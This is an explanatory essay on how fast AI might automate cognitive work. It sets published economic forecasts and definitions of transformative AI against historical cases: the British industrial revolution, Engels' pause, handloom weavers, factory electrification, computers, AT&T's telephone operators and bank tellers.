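# How fast will AI automate cognitive work? Historical analogies, forecasts and the evidence so far

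## What is being forecast, and what "comparable to the industrial revolution" means

Cognitive work is paid work that produces information or decisions. It includes software development, design, writing, analysis and administration. Computers took over parts of it, such as payroll calculations and filing, decades ago. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now attempt a far wider range of this work. Economists, AI researchers and company leaders disagree about how quickly these systems will take it over and how that would affect output, wages and jobs.

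Forecasts of AI's economic effects vary enormously. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the published figures. Near the high end, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. Near the low end, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group, projects that AI will have made the US economy 1.5% larger by 2035. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) considers a much larger change than Amodei does. It gives a 10% or greater chance that the world economy will grow by 30% a year, ten times its usual pace, at some point this century. At the other extreme, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each, and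 estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. The OECD's estimate is in between, at 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for countries where much of the work suits AI.

Some of this gap arises because the figures measure different things. Wharton's 1.5% is a one-off gain that builds up over a decade, while Davidson's 30% is growth in a single year. Davidson also looks as far as 2100, whereas Acemoglu deliberately stopped at ten years and doubted that anyone could forecast further, as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out. Someone could consistently expect very little by 2035 and a great deal by 2070.

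The people don't divide neatly into camps either. In July 2026 Acemoglu joined more than 200 economists and AI researchers in backing the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement about an economic transformation larger and much faster than the industrial revolution. In the text that McKendrick (2026) reproduces, AI "may" become radically more powerful over the next ten years and this "could" transform the economy, so a person can sign it and still expect 0.07 points a year.

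### Tasks, jobs and productivity

Most research on the subject divides jobs into tasks, which are units of work such as reviewing a contract. A paralegal's tasks, for example, include reviewing contracts, filing documents, phoning clients and chasing signatures. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's institute, goes further and treats each contract review as a separate instance, because a law firm may use AI for routine leases and lawyers for mergers. It classes management, professional, sales and office occupations as cognitive, which covers 62.4% of US workers. That count is generous because it includes nurses and schoolteachers, who spend much of their day on work no computer could do, though any two-way split simplifies, as the paper notes.

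Automation means that a machine does a task that a person used to do, as when an AI reads a lease and no lawyer does. Augmentation means that the person still does the task, but faster or better, as when a lawyer reads a lease in which an AI has already marked the unusual clauses. Augmentation can also reduce the demand for workers. If lawyers need half the time per lease and clients order fewer than twice as many leases, the firm needs fewer lawyer-hours.

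Exposure is an estimate of how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up. If AI could help with 20 hours of a clerk's 40-hour week, the clerk's job is half exposed, even if the clerk has never used AI. Korinek and colleagues also use "observed exposure", which counts the tasks that people already bring to Anthropic's model Claude, giving half weight to tasks where Claude only assists. This averages 22% in cognitive occupations and 1% in others. Because it measures actual use, it will usually be much lower than exposure in the ordinary sense.

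Economists measure the effect on the whole economy through productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and its growth is the usual measure of technical progress. Suppose a translation agency buys everyone better computers and delivers 5% more text in the same working hours. Its labour productivity rises by 5%, but its TFP rises by less because it is also using more capital. If it delivers 5% more text with the same hours and the same equipment, its TFP also rises by 5%.

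The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, conventionally estimated at about 60% in the United States. When a machine takes over contract review, money that used to be a paralegal's salary becomes income for the machine's owner, and the labour share falls a little.

A general-purpose technology is one that spreads across most of the economy and prompts further inventions, as electricity led to the light bulb and the telephone. The economist Chad Syverson thinks AI is plausibly the newest one. That is already a large claim, since Syverson (2026) finds that earlier general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two.

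### How big is "transformative"?

The comparison with the industrial revolution sets a much higher bar than that. Its standard form comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk and is now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that causes a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural revolution (the prehistoric shift to farming) or the industrial revolution. The definition deliberately leaves open whether the system resembles a human mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually defined as AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. An AI system could be very bad at most of these tasks and still count as transformative, for instance by speeding up a few important sciences.

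Because "comparable" leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed test that an AI system can pass in any of three ways. It could do everything a human scientist does and so develop another technology that changes the world. It could itself be a surveillance or weapons technology with a comparable impact. Or it could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Only the last of these is directly about automating work, and it concerns what the AI can do, so a system could pass before any employer had used it.

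Readers kept taking the definition to mean something smaller. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) attributes this partly to talk in business and policy circles of a "fourth industrial revolution", which places AI in a series after steam, then electricity and mass production, then computers. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the chart, including those around the Black Death, both world wars and the supposed second and third industrial revolutions. So an AI that mattered as much as electricity would belong in the series but still fall far short of "transformative" in Karnofsky's sense.

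Definitions of "transformative AI" vary widely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) collects four, one of which covers any AI that goes beyond a narrow task and falls short of superintelligence. It proposes three separate levels instead: a lasting change in one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war; a broad change like the one electricity brought; and a change in the whole path of human life and welfare, for which its only examples are the agricultural and industrial revolutions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is much stricter and reserves the term for AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people. Two forecasters who give the same date for "transformative AI" may therefore be predicting events of very different size.

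The 2016 definition also contains no timetable, so a change that met it could take as long as the industrial revolution did. Later writers added speed to the definition. In December 2025, for example, the *Digitalist Papers*, a Stanford essay series, described a transformation comparable to the industrial revolution "but on a much shorter timescale" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Evidence that the change will be that large does not necessarily show that it will be fast.

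### From a phrase to a growth rate

Economists have tried to replace the historical comparison with a number. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, set the threshold for transformative AI at total factor productivity (TFP) growth of at least three to five times the historical average, according to the summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Postwar TFP growth in the United States has been about 1% a year, so the threshold is 3–5%. Firms also add machines as output rises, so labour productivity would grow faster, at 5–8% a year if labour's share of income is 60% and capital grows as fast as output. For comparison, Syverson puts growth in the 1995–2004 boom at nearly 3%, and says no whole economy has yet seen a boost as large as the 5 to 10 percentage points a year that some enthusiasts predict from AI.

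Davidson's report uses a still higher threshold, defining "explosive growth" as growth of 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of all countries. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI itself by growth of 20–30% a year.

These growth rates are easiest to compare by how long output takes to double. At a growth rate *g*, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), which is 35 years at 2% and about 2.6 years at 30%. The table applies this formula to several forecasts, adding the smaller ones to a baseline of 2% a year. For Acemoglu's forecast, it uses his figure for output, which MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives as 1.1–1.6% over the decade.

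| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years (now = 1) | Forecast or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.22 | US economy without AI, as Korinek and colleagues assume |
| 2.1% | 33 | 1.23 | Baseline plus the low end of Acemoglu's range |
| 3.3% | 21 | 1.38 | Baseline plus the top of the OECD range |
| 15% | 5 | 4.0 | Most extreme 2030 scenario of Korinek and colleagues |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | Explosive growth, as Davidson defines it |

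The first two rows describe nearly the same world, and people living through the second would need statistics to notice the difference. The last row is hard to picture, so Davidson gives examples. The electrification of factories and homes in Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950. At ten times the pace, it would take seven years, and going from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983 to 3.5 billion smartphone users would take four.

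As those examples of wiring houses and building phone masts suggest, the forecast of 30% growth covers more than office work. Davidson says AI would have to replace people in most jobs, including frontier research and running and upgrading factories. Growth estimates for automating cognitive work alone are lower, though still very high. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and US output is then growing by 15% a year. TFP growth reaches 7.3%, which meets the threshold of three to five times the average. In their middle scenario, where AI matters more than the internet did, TFP growth reaches 2.3%, below the threshold. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

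### Three links between an AI system and an economic change

Forecasting how fast AI will automate cognitive work means forecasting when AI will be able to do the work, when people and firms will use it, and when that use will change output and employment. Karger and colleagues complain that public debate usually conflates these questions. Their survey defined AI progress purely by capability and counted an ability as achieved only if AI matched today's human cost and reliability. It also reminded forecasters that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating AI into a business could delay its use.

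In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the gain in total factor productivity is approximately the labour share, times the fraction of work that AI can affect, times the fraction of that work for which people use it, times the saving on each use (in logarithms). In the middle scenario for 2030, AI can affect 30% of work, people use it for 40% of that work, and the saving is 0.45. With a labour share of 0.6, the gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

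With the cautious values of 20% of work, 20% use and a saving of 0.30, the gain drops to 0.7%. With the extreme values of 50%, 60% and 0.80, it is about 14%, or 13.4% when the model is solved exactly. Each input differs by at most a factor of three between the two cases, but the results differ by a factor of about twenty. Much of the difference between published forecasts could arise this way, without anyone making an unreasonable assumption about any single input.

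The formula doesn't distinguish between AI that automates work and AI that augments workers. The difference barely affects TFP, but it determines how much income moves from workers to owners of capital and how many people must look for other work. Fast growth in output and fast job loss are therefore separate predictions.

The last link also involves the most difficult argument. Even a very capable and widely used AI may run into bottlenecks, tasks it cannot yet do that limit its total effect. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe work by the economist Ben Jones in which physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption hold back innovation however much machine intelligence is available. They had asked their contributors to take transformative AI as given, which assumes the first link and leaves the others open.

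Each kind of evidence covers a different part of this chain. Benchmarks and tests on professional tasks measure capability, but not whether firms will buy the AI. Surveys of workers and businesses measure adoption. Experiments that time people with and without AI measure the time saved per use, but only on the tasks the experimenters chose. Employment records and national accounts reflect the combined effect of all three, so they are the most relevant evidence, but also the slowest to appear and the hardest to interpret. Flat productivity could mean that AI is weak, that it is strong but little used, or that it is widely used on tasks that hardly matter. Korinek and colleagues consider the muted labour-market effects so far consistent with both a future of small changes and the first months of their extreme scenario.

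Economic history provides a long record of how quickly firms adopted earlier machines and what happened to the people who had been doing the work, but it can't be used to predict what a language model will be able to do in 2030.

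## What happened to output, wages and jobs in the British industrial revolution

Most comparisons between AI and the industrial revolution refer to Britain between about the 1760s and the 1830s, when inventors mechanised cotton spinning, improved the steam engine and found cheaper ways to make iron. Historians now estimate that the economy grew slowly for two generations and then somewhat faster, though they once described these decades as a sudden leap.

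In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) combined the most widely used estimates of British output and earnings. The table shows annual growth in output per worker and in the real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living).

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

At the 1800–1830 rate, output per worker would take 110 years to double. Total output grew faster because the population was growing too, but even in 1830–1860 it rose by only 2.3% a year, slightly more than the 2% that Korinek and colleagues assume for the United States without AI. If AI produced the annual growth rates of the industrial revolution, it would not be a boom by today's standards. Comparing AI to the industrial revolution makes sense only for the total change over a century or more. By Allen's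 figures, output per worker rose about 2.8-fold between 1780 and 1900, and it kept rising afterwards.

Economic historians have repeatedly lowered their estimates of growth in output per worker in the early decades. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole put it at 1.3% a year for 1800–1830. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later re-estimated British output, and Allen's 0.63% is based on their work. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) estimates 0.31% from newer annual data. Average growth was low mainly because the famous inventions affected only a few industries. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed just 13.4% of workers, and farming and most services apart from transport had changed little.

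### The slow spread of steam

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. Sixty years later, Britain's steam engines supplied a total of 160,000 horsepower, the same as its water wheels and about as much as 1,000 modern cars, according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026).

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) attributes the delay mainly to cost. Watt's low-pressure engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century did with 5. High-pressure engines needed better boilers, so they became worthwhile in textile mills only from the 1840s, and physicists could not properly explain why high pressure saved fuel until about 1850. In a typical Lancashire mill, one steam horsepower cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 by 1870. Britain then had about 2 million steam horsepower, though almost half of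 it was still in mines and cotton mills.

Crafts then estimated that steam engines and railways together added 0.01 percentage points to the yearly growth of output per worker in 1760–1800, 0.02 in 1800–1830, 0.20 in 1830–1850 and 0.38 in 1850–1870. The largest effect came at least 80 years after Watt's patent. Acemoglu's estimate for AI, about 0.07 points a year over its first decade, is several times what steam added before 1830. An economist who measured steam's contribution perfectly in 1825 would have found almost nothing, so a small early effect is weak evidence about the eventual one.

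People living through the British industrial revolution had little reason to think it was a revolution. The Economics Observatory, a British website where economists answer public questions, dates faster productivity growth from about 1820, when people were experiencing a post-war slump, poverty and unrest.

### Engels' pause

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% and the real wage by 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 account of the English working class accused industrialists of growing rich on their workers' misery, because the figures seemed to support that accusation.

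Allen explains both halves with one model. The new industries needed mills and machines, and their workers needed houses in the growing towns. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.2, rather than the usual assumption of 1, so employers could not easily use more labour to make up for missing capital. Capital was therefore scarce, and the profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%. Capital's share of national income rose from about 20% to over 40%, while labour's fell from about 60% to about half. Workers saved almost nothing, so nearly all investment came out of profits and rents. As profits grew, investment rose from 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By mid-century the stock of capital had caught up with the new methods, and wages began to rise with productivity.

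When Allen ran the model without population growth, the gap between wages and output almost disappeared, because investors no longer had to equip and house so many additional workers.

The pause in wage growth has become a standard warning about AI. Fortune's *Why your boss loves AI and you hate it* (2026) says pay stagnated for more than 50 years while productivity soared. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from a think tank that favours new technology, calls this account contested at best and says activists use it to slow AI down.

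The serious challenge comes from Crafts's 2020 paper, and it depends on how one adjusts wages for prices. Suppose a mill pays a weaver the same money wage while the price of its cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same. The weaver can buy no more bread than before. But the owner has to sell twice as much cloth to pay the wage, so labour has become more expensive for the mill. Economists call the weaver's measure the consumption wage and the owner's measure the product wage. To work out who received the income from production, one needs the product wage, and Allen did not have the price data to calculate it. Crafts did, and the results (growth per year) look quite different:

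| Measure | 1770–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 0.43% | 0.31% | 0.92% |
| Consumption wage | 0.30% | 0.15% | 1.01% |
| Product wage | 0.14% | 0.59% | 0.99% |

In the decades that Allen calls the heart of the pause, product wages grew faster than output per worker. Allen's 2009 figures show labour's share of income falling from 55.8% in 1800 to 44.4% in 1860, while Crafts's show it rising to 60.2%. Profits took a growing share, but Crafts finds that this came from landowners, whose share fell from 21.8% in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860.

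Allen and Crafts agree that the purchasing power of wages hardly rose between 1800 and 1830. They disagree about who received the gains, and the evidence for a large shift from workers to factory owners now looks much weaker than it did in 2009. The wage data are also uncertain. Crafts lists estimates of the rise in real earnings between 1780 and 1840 ranging from 12% to 46.5%.

### Two claims in The Economist

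In May 2026 The Economist used this scholarship to argue that the pause is a poor guide to AI. It dates the pause to 1790–1840 and says wages grew no more slowly then than in the half-century before. That claim is easy to defend for product wages, which fell slightly between 1770 and 1790 and then rose by 43% by 1840. It is doubtful for consumption wages, which grew by about 0.45% a year from 1770 to 1790 and 0.3% a year from 1790 to 1840. Crafts's series starts in 1770, so it covers only the last 20 years of the earlier half-century.

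Real wages grew slowly, but they still did better than earlier history would have suggested. Population growth tripled, from 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% a year in the following half-century. Based on how wages had responded to population growth in the past, Crafts calculates that the extra people should have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820, but wages rose by 11.6%.

The Economist also says that the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. Crafts's growth rates for labour imply a similar rise, almost a tripling between 1770 and 1860. The population grew at a similar rate, which accounts for most of the increase. These figures are good evidence that machines did not stop Britain from employing a fast-growing population, but they do not show that machines created the jobs or that the people who lost work to them found equally good work.

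The magazine ends its historical argument with Crafts's remark that the industrial revolution is "not a template". The full sentence is about technologies that give productivity a "rapid and substantial boost" while labour's share of income falls for a long time. Britain was not such a case, partly because the boost was so small. If AI raises productivity quickly, the British experience is therefore little guide to whether workers will gain or lose.

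### Spinners, weavers and the power loom

National averages don't show what happened to people whose task a machine took over. The two main steps in making cotton cloth are spinning, which twists the fibre into yarn, and weaving, which interlaces the yarn on a loom. Before the 1760s people did both by hand, mostly at home.

Spinning was mechanised before weaving. The spinning jenny, invented in the 1760s, let one person spin several threads at once, and larger machines followed in the 1770s. Home spinners could not compete, but cheap and plentiful yarn increased the demand for weavers. Many former spinners took up weaving, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* Crafts's figures show that the number of handloom weavers in cotton rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Weavers benefited because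 mechanised spinning had made weaving, which was still done by hand, the bottleneck.

The power loom arrived about a generation after the spinning machines. One machine made more cloth than 10 to 20 handweavers, and it was too big for a cottage. Factories hired relatively few people to run the looms, so this time the displaced workers had no obvious alternative work. By 1830 a handloom weaver's pay had fallen back to 75 pence a week. A weaver who started at 20 in 1805, the best year, was 45 by then and earned about a quarter as much in money. Prices had fallen too, so the loss in purchasing power was smaller but still ruinous. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes handloom weavers in mid-century Manchester who worked 18 hours a day to survive.

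Handloom weavers' pay collapsed long before most of their jobs disappeared. By 1820 they earned less than half what they had in 1806, yet there were still 240,000 of them, more than six times as many as in 1780. By 1850 the number had fallen to 43,000. Employment counts can fail to show the effects of automation for many years if workers accept lower pay because they have no better alternative.

In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* conceding that it could harm workers. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) uses Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's account of the weavers as evidence against the belief that technology benefits everyone. Many farm labourers also lost their winter earnings to threshing machines, which they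 smashed in riots in 1830–1832.

Other people moved up as new kinds of work appeared, and the lower middle class grew from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. These figures describe the country at two dates, so we can't tell from them whether any weavers or threshing labourers were among the families that rose.

### How far the analogy holds

The best argument for comparing AI to the industrial revolution is scale. Muehlhauser found that the industrial revolution dwarfed every other event on six measures: life expectancy, output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, a score for the capacity to wage war, and the share of people living in a democracy. If AI could do most paid work, a change of this size would be at least conceivable. Muehlhauser also looked for long-run data on happiness and social ties but found none.

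However, world averages over centuries can't show what happened to particular people over a few decades, and output per person can rise even when wages don't. Life expectancy in England and Wales was 41.1 years in the 1810s and 41.2 in the 1860s, according to slides from the Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work*. It rose in London, other towns and the countryside, but the national average barely changed because so many people moved into large towns, where lives were more than ten years shorter than in the countryside.

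The argument that AI will do for thought what steam did for muscle fits the textile cases only loosely. Inventors developed all the major cotton machines for power sources other than steam, and the power loom replaced a skilled craft rather than brute strength, which arguably makes it a closer parallel to AI than the steam engine. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, credits two centuries of machines with taking over hard physical labour and raising workers' incomes about tenfold, while people moved into more interesting, cognitive work. This longer history is less reassuring than it sounds, because AI could automate the work they moved into.

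In UVA Today's *How Will AI Fundamentally Transform Our Economy?* (2025), Korinek said AI was about to transform the economy in ways comparable to the industrial revolution. But Korinek's lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025) argues that the effect on workers could be the opposite. Before industrialisation, land was the scarce resource. An extra worker on the same fields produced barely enough to eat, so most people lived near subsistence. Machines then allowed production to grow without more land, and their number grew much faster than the population, so labour became the scarce resource. Korinek believes this scarcity is why living standards in rich countries are now about 20 times higher. If AI can do a worker's job, a company can add labour by building another server farm, and competition pushes the worker's wage towards the cost of running the machine.

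In Allen's model, investment eventually ended the pause in wage growth in nineteenth-century Britain because new machines needed people to work with them. If new machines replace people instead, more investment adds to the supply of labour and need not raise wages.

Whether Korinek is right depends on how much work AI can take over. His paper with Jones counts 62.4% of workers as having cognitive occupations, but he estimates that only 10–20% of the economy is purely cognitive, because most jobs include some physical work. As long as robots can't do that part, human labor stays scarce. In one of his simulations, wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks and then plunge. Handloom weavers' pay followed a similar path, but theirs was a single trade, and the rest of the economy kept hiring.

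The British record is least useful for predicting how fast AI will spread. Steam spread slowly because early engines wasted coal, boilers were weak and scientists did not yet understand heat. None of these obstacles applies to AI, which has different ones. The delay has also varied between technologies. Crafts puts it at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and finds that by 1974–1990 computers were already adding more to US productivity growth each year than steam ever did in Britain. The Economist is right that no technology has yet spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for long, but that is reassuring about AI only if AI spreads slowly too.

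## How later machines changed office, factory and craft work, and how long it took

The machines that followed steam took over work closer to the kind that AI affects. Electric motors changed factories from the 1880s, automatic switches replaced telephone operators, cash machines took over some of bank tellers' work, and computers reached almost every office. In most of these cases, decades passed between the first working machine and its full effect.

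### Electric motors in factories

In a factory of 1880, one large steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks: the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, a breakdown could stop the whole factory, and the machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

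Factory owners began using electric motors in about 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. In the 1890s some of them gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft. Later they put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts, an arrangement called unit drive. Motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929.

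Factories gained far more from the new layouts that electric motors allowed than from cheaper power. Without shafts, owners could place machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without adding any floor area. Manufacturers often got 20–30% more output from the same space, machines and workers, according to reports the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised in 1901. Giving each group of machines its own motor typically cut a factory's coal use by 20–25%, but fuel was only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total.

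Manufacturers therefore knew about the benefits by 1901, yet motors did not supply half of factory power until about 1919. The economist Paul David gave the best-known explanation in a 1990 essay, quoted in Pethokoukis (2023), *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. It was unprofitable for owners to scrap steam-era factories that still worked. Architects and engineers also had to work out new layouts for each kind of plant, and few had experience doing this. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914–1917.

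Total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a cause common to nearly all of them, but electricity was probably not the only one. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial workers' real hourly pay was 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade before. David and Wright argue that expensive labour pushed firms to hire more carefully and reorganise jobs just as they were building electric plants. If they are right, nobody could have forecast the date of the surge from the technology alone.

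The surge did not create more factory work either. In the figures Devine reproduces, manufacturing output rose by 64% between 1919 and 1929 while hours worked fell by 5%.

### Computers, Solow's remark and the J-curve

In July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Reed College's *Information Technology and Productivity*). Yet the computer share of US equipment investment, adjusted for prices, rose from almost nothing in 1975 to more than 27% in 1996, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

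Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed the common explanations for the paradox. One is that computers were not really "everywhere", because they were still a small part of the capital stock, which is everything firms own, including buildings, vehicles and old machinery. This is compatible with the 27% figure, which covers what firms bought in a year.

David argued that it was too early for computers to have raised productivity much. As much time had passed between the first memory chips and 1990 as between Edison's light bulb and 1900, when electricity had not yet raised productivity much either. US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, which made the comparison look very good.

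*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models this kind of delay. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology must also invest in new procedures, training and reorganised jobs. National accounts measure these "intangible" investments poorly. They count the wages of the people doing the reorganising as a cost, but often do not count the new way of working as output.

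Suppose that 100 clerks at an insurance company settle 1,000 claims a day. The company buys new software, and ten of the clerks spend a year redesigning the process around it. The others settle 900 claims a day, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the company has also produced a better process. The next year all 100 clerks are back on claims and settle 1,200 a day. Measured productivity rises by a third in one year, although the new process is only 20% better than the old one. A plot of measured productivity over time dips and then climbs, like a letter J.

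When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted US data for the intangible investments that went with computer hardware and software, TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. This supports the view that official statistics understated the computer's contribution. But people can also use the J-curve to excuse any technology that disappoints, because a firm that wastes a year reorganising around useless software shows the same dip. Telling useful reorganisation from waste before the gains arrive requires evidence that the new processes work, like Crocker's reports from electrified factories.

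### Why AT&T took so long to replace its operators

Telephone operators connected calls by plugging a wire into a switchboard for the number the caller requested, a task that looks easy to automate. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine that could do it. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. It replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978.

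Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives and newspaper reports to find out why AT&T was slow to adopt automatic telephone switches. The company had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and knew the technology well, so the most obvious obstacles did not apply.

Part of the delay was technical. In AT&T's trials in the early 1900s, the machines were no better than operators and saved little money. They matched operators' speed and error rates only in about 1917, and the company's engineers then expected them to cut the need for operators by 70–80%.

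The other difficulty was that the whole business depended on operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who were lost. Telephones had no dials, and numbers in big cities began with the name of an exchange, which callers could not dial until AT&T put letters next to the digits. The company also had to rewire exchanges, print new directories, teach the public to dial and persuade regulators to approve new prices.

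Feigenbaum and Gross express this in a small model. Each of a firm's activities combines its own task with one shared task, such as connecting calls. Automating either task cuts the cost of an activity by α/2, and doing both by hand or both by machine saves a further β. A firm that automates only the shared task gains α/2 but loses β, so if β is larger than α/2, this never pays, however cheap the machine is. Automating everything saves α and keeps β, but the firm must buy machines for every task. A firm may therefore wait years before automating anything, and then automate almost all its tasks.

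Once AT&T started introducing dial service, city size was the main factor in which cities got it first. A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. The cost of connecting calls by hand therefore grew much faster than the number of customers, so big cities had far more to gain from machines. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those ranked below 500. Across AT&T's whole system, dial service had reached 32% by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

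AT&T was a regulated monopoly, but Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that a lack of competition explains its slow switch to automatic exchanges. They note that the regulators' rules rewarded capital spending and that other countries were as slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia's switch lasted from 1912 to 1991. But both networks were state monopolies, so we can't tell from them what competition would have done.

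The US tax authority also had to reorganise its clerical work to process returns by computer in the 1960s. It had to create a new system for identifying taxpayers, move work from local to central offices and review its entire organisation. Some uses of AI need much less adjustment. Feigenbaum and Gross cite the argument that AI spread quickly in product recommendations and fraud detection, where it could be added to an existing process, and slowly in drug discovery, where it could not.

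The slow national pace did little to protect operators, because most smaller cities switched to dial all at once, and the number of operators there fell by nearly half. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, linked census records to follow the women affected. Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as those before them, because clerical and service work grew. But ten years later, women who had been operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working.

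### Bank tellers, and when cheaper work means more jobs

Bank tellers are the standard example of workers whose jobs survived automation. US banks installed their first cash machines in the 1970s and many more from the mid-1990s, until there were over 400,000. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, found that the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. But branches had become cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43%. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling services. According to the University of Michigan, teller jobs rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010.

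Cash machines probably helped teller employment less than this suggests. With 13 tellers per branch instead of 20, banks needed 54% more branches to keep the same number of tellers. They opened 43% more, which implies about 7% fewer tellers in urban branches. Teller employment grew only modestly, and some of the growth since 1970 must have come from a larger population and a richer economy.

It also did not last. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but after 2010 customers began to bank by phone, which made many branch visits unnecessary. Banks closed branches, and the number of tellers fell by more than a third, to roughly 350,000 in the US government's count for 2023.

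Whether automation adds or removes jobs in an occupation depends partly on how customers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, *e*. Suppose a machine halves both the labour needed per unit and the price. Customers then buy 2^*e* times as much, so employment is multiplied by 2^(*e* − 1). Employment rises by about 41% if *e* = 1.5, stays the same if *e* = 1, and falls by about 29% if *e* = 0.5.

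American farming is a case of low elasticity of demand, since people do not eat twice as much when food costs half as much. Farms employed 41% of US workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, according to Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed*. The title refers to the whole economy, where other industries hired the farmers' children, and does not imply that people can stay in a particular occupation.

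Bessen uses cloth as his example of highly elastic demand. Power looms removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard, yet the number of factory weavers grew during the nineteenth century because people bought so much more cloth. Handloom weavers did not share in this growth, as the British record showed.

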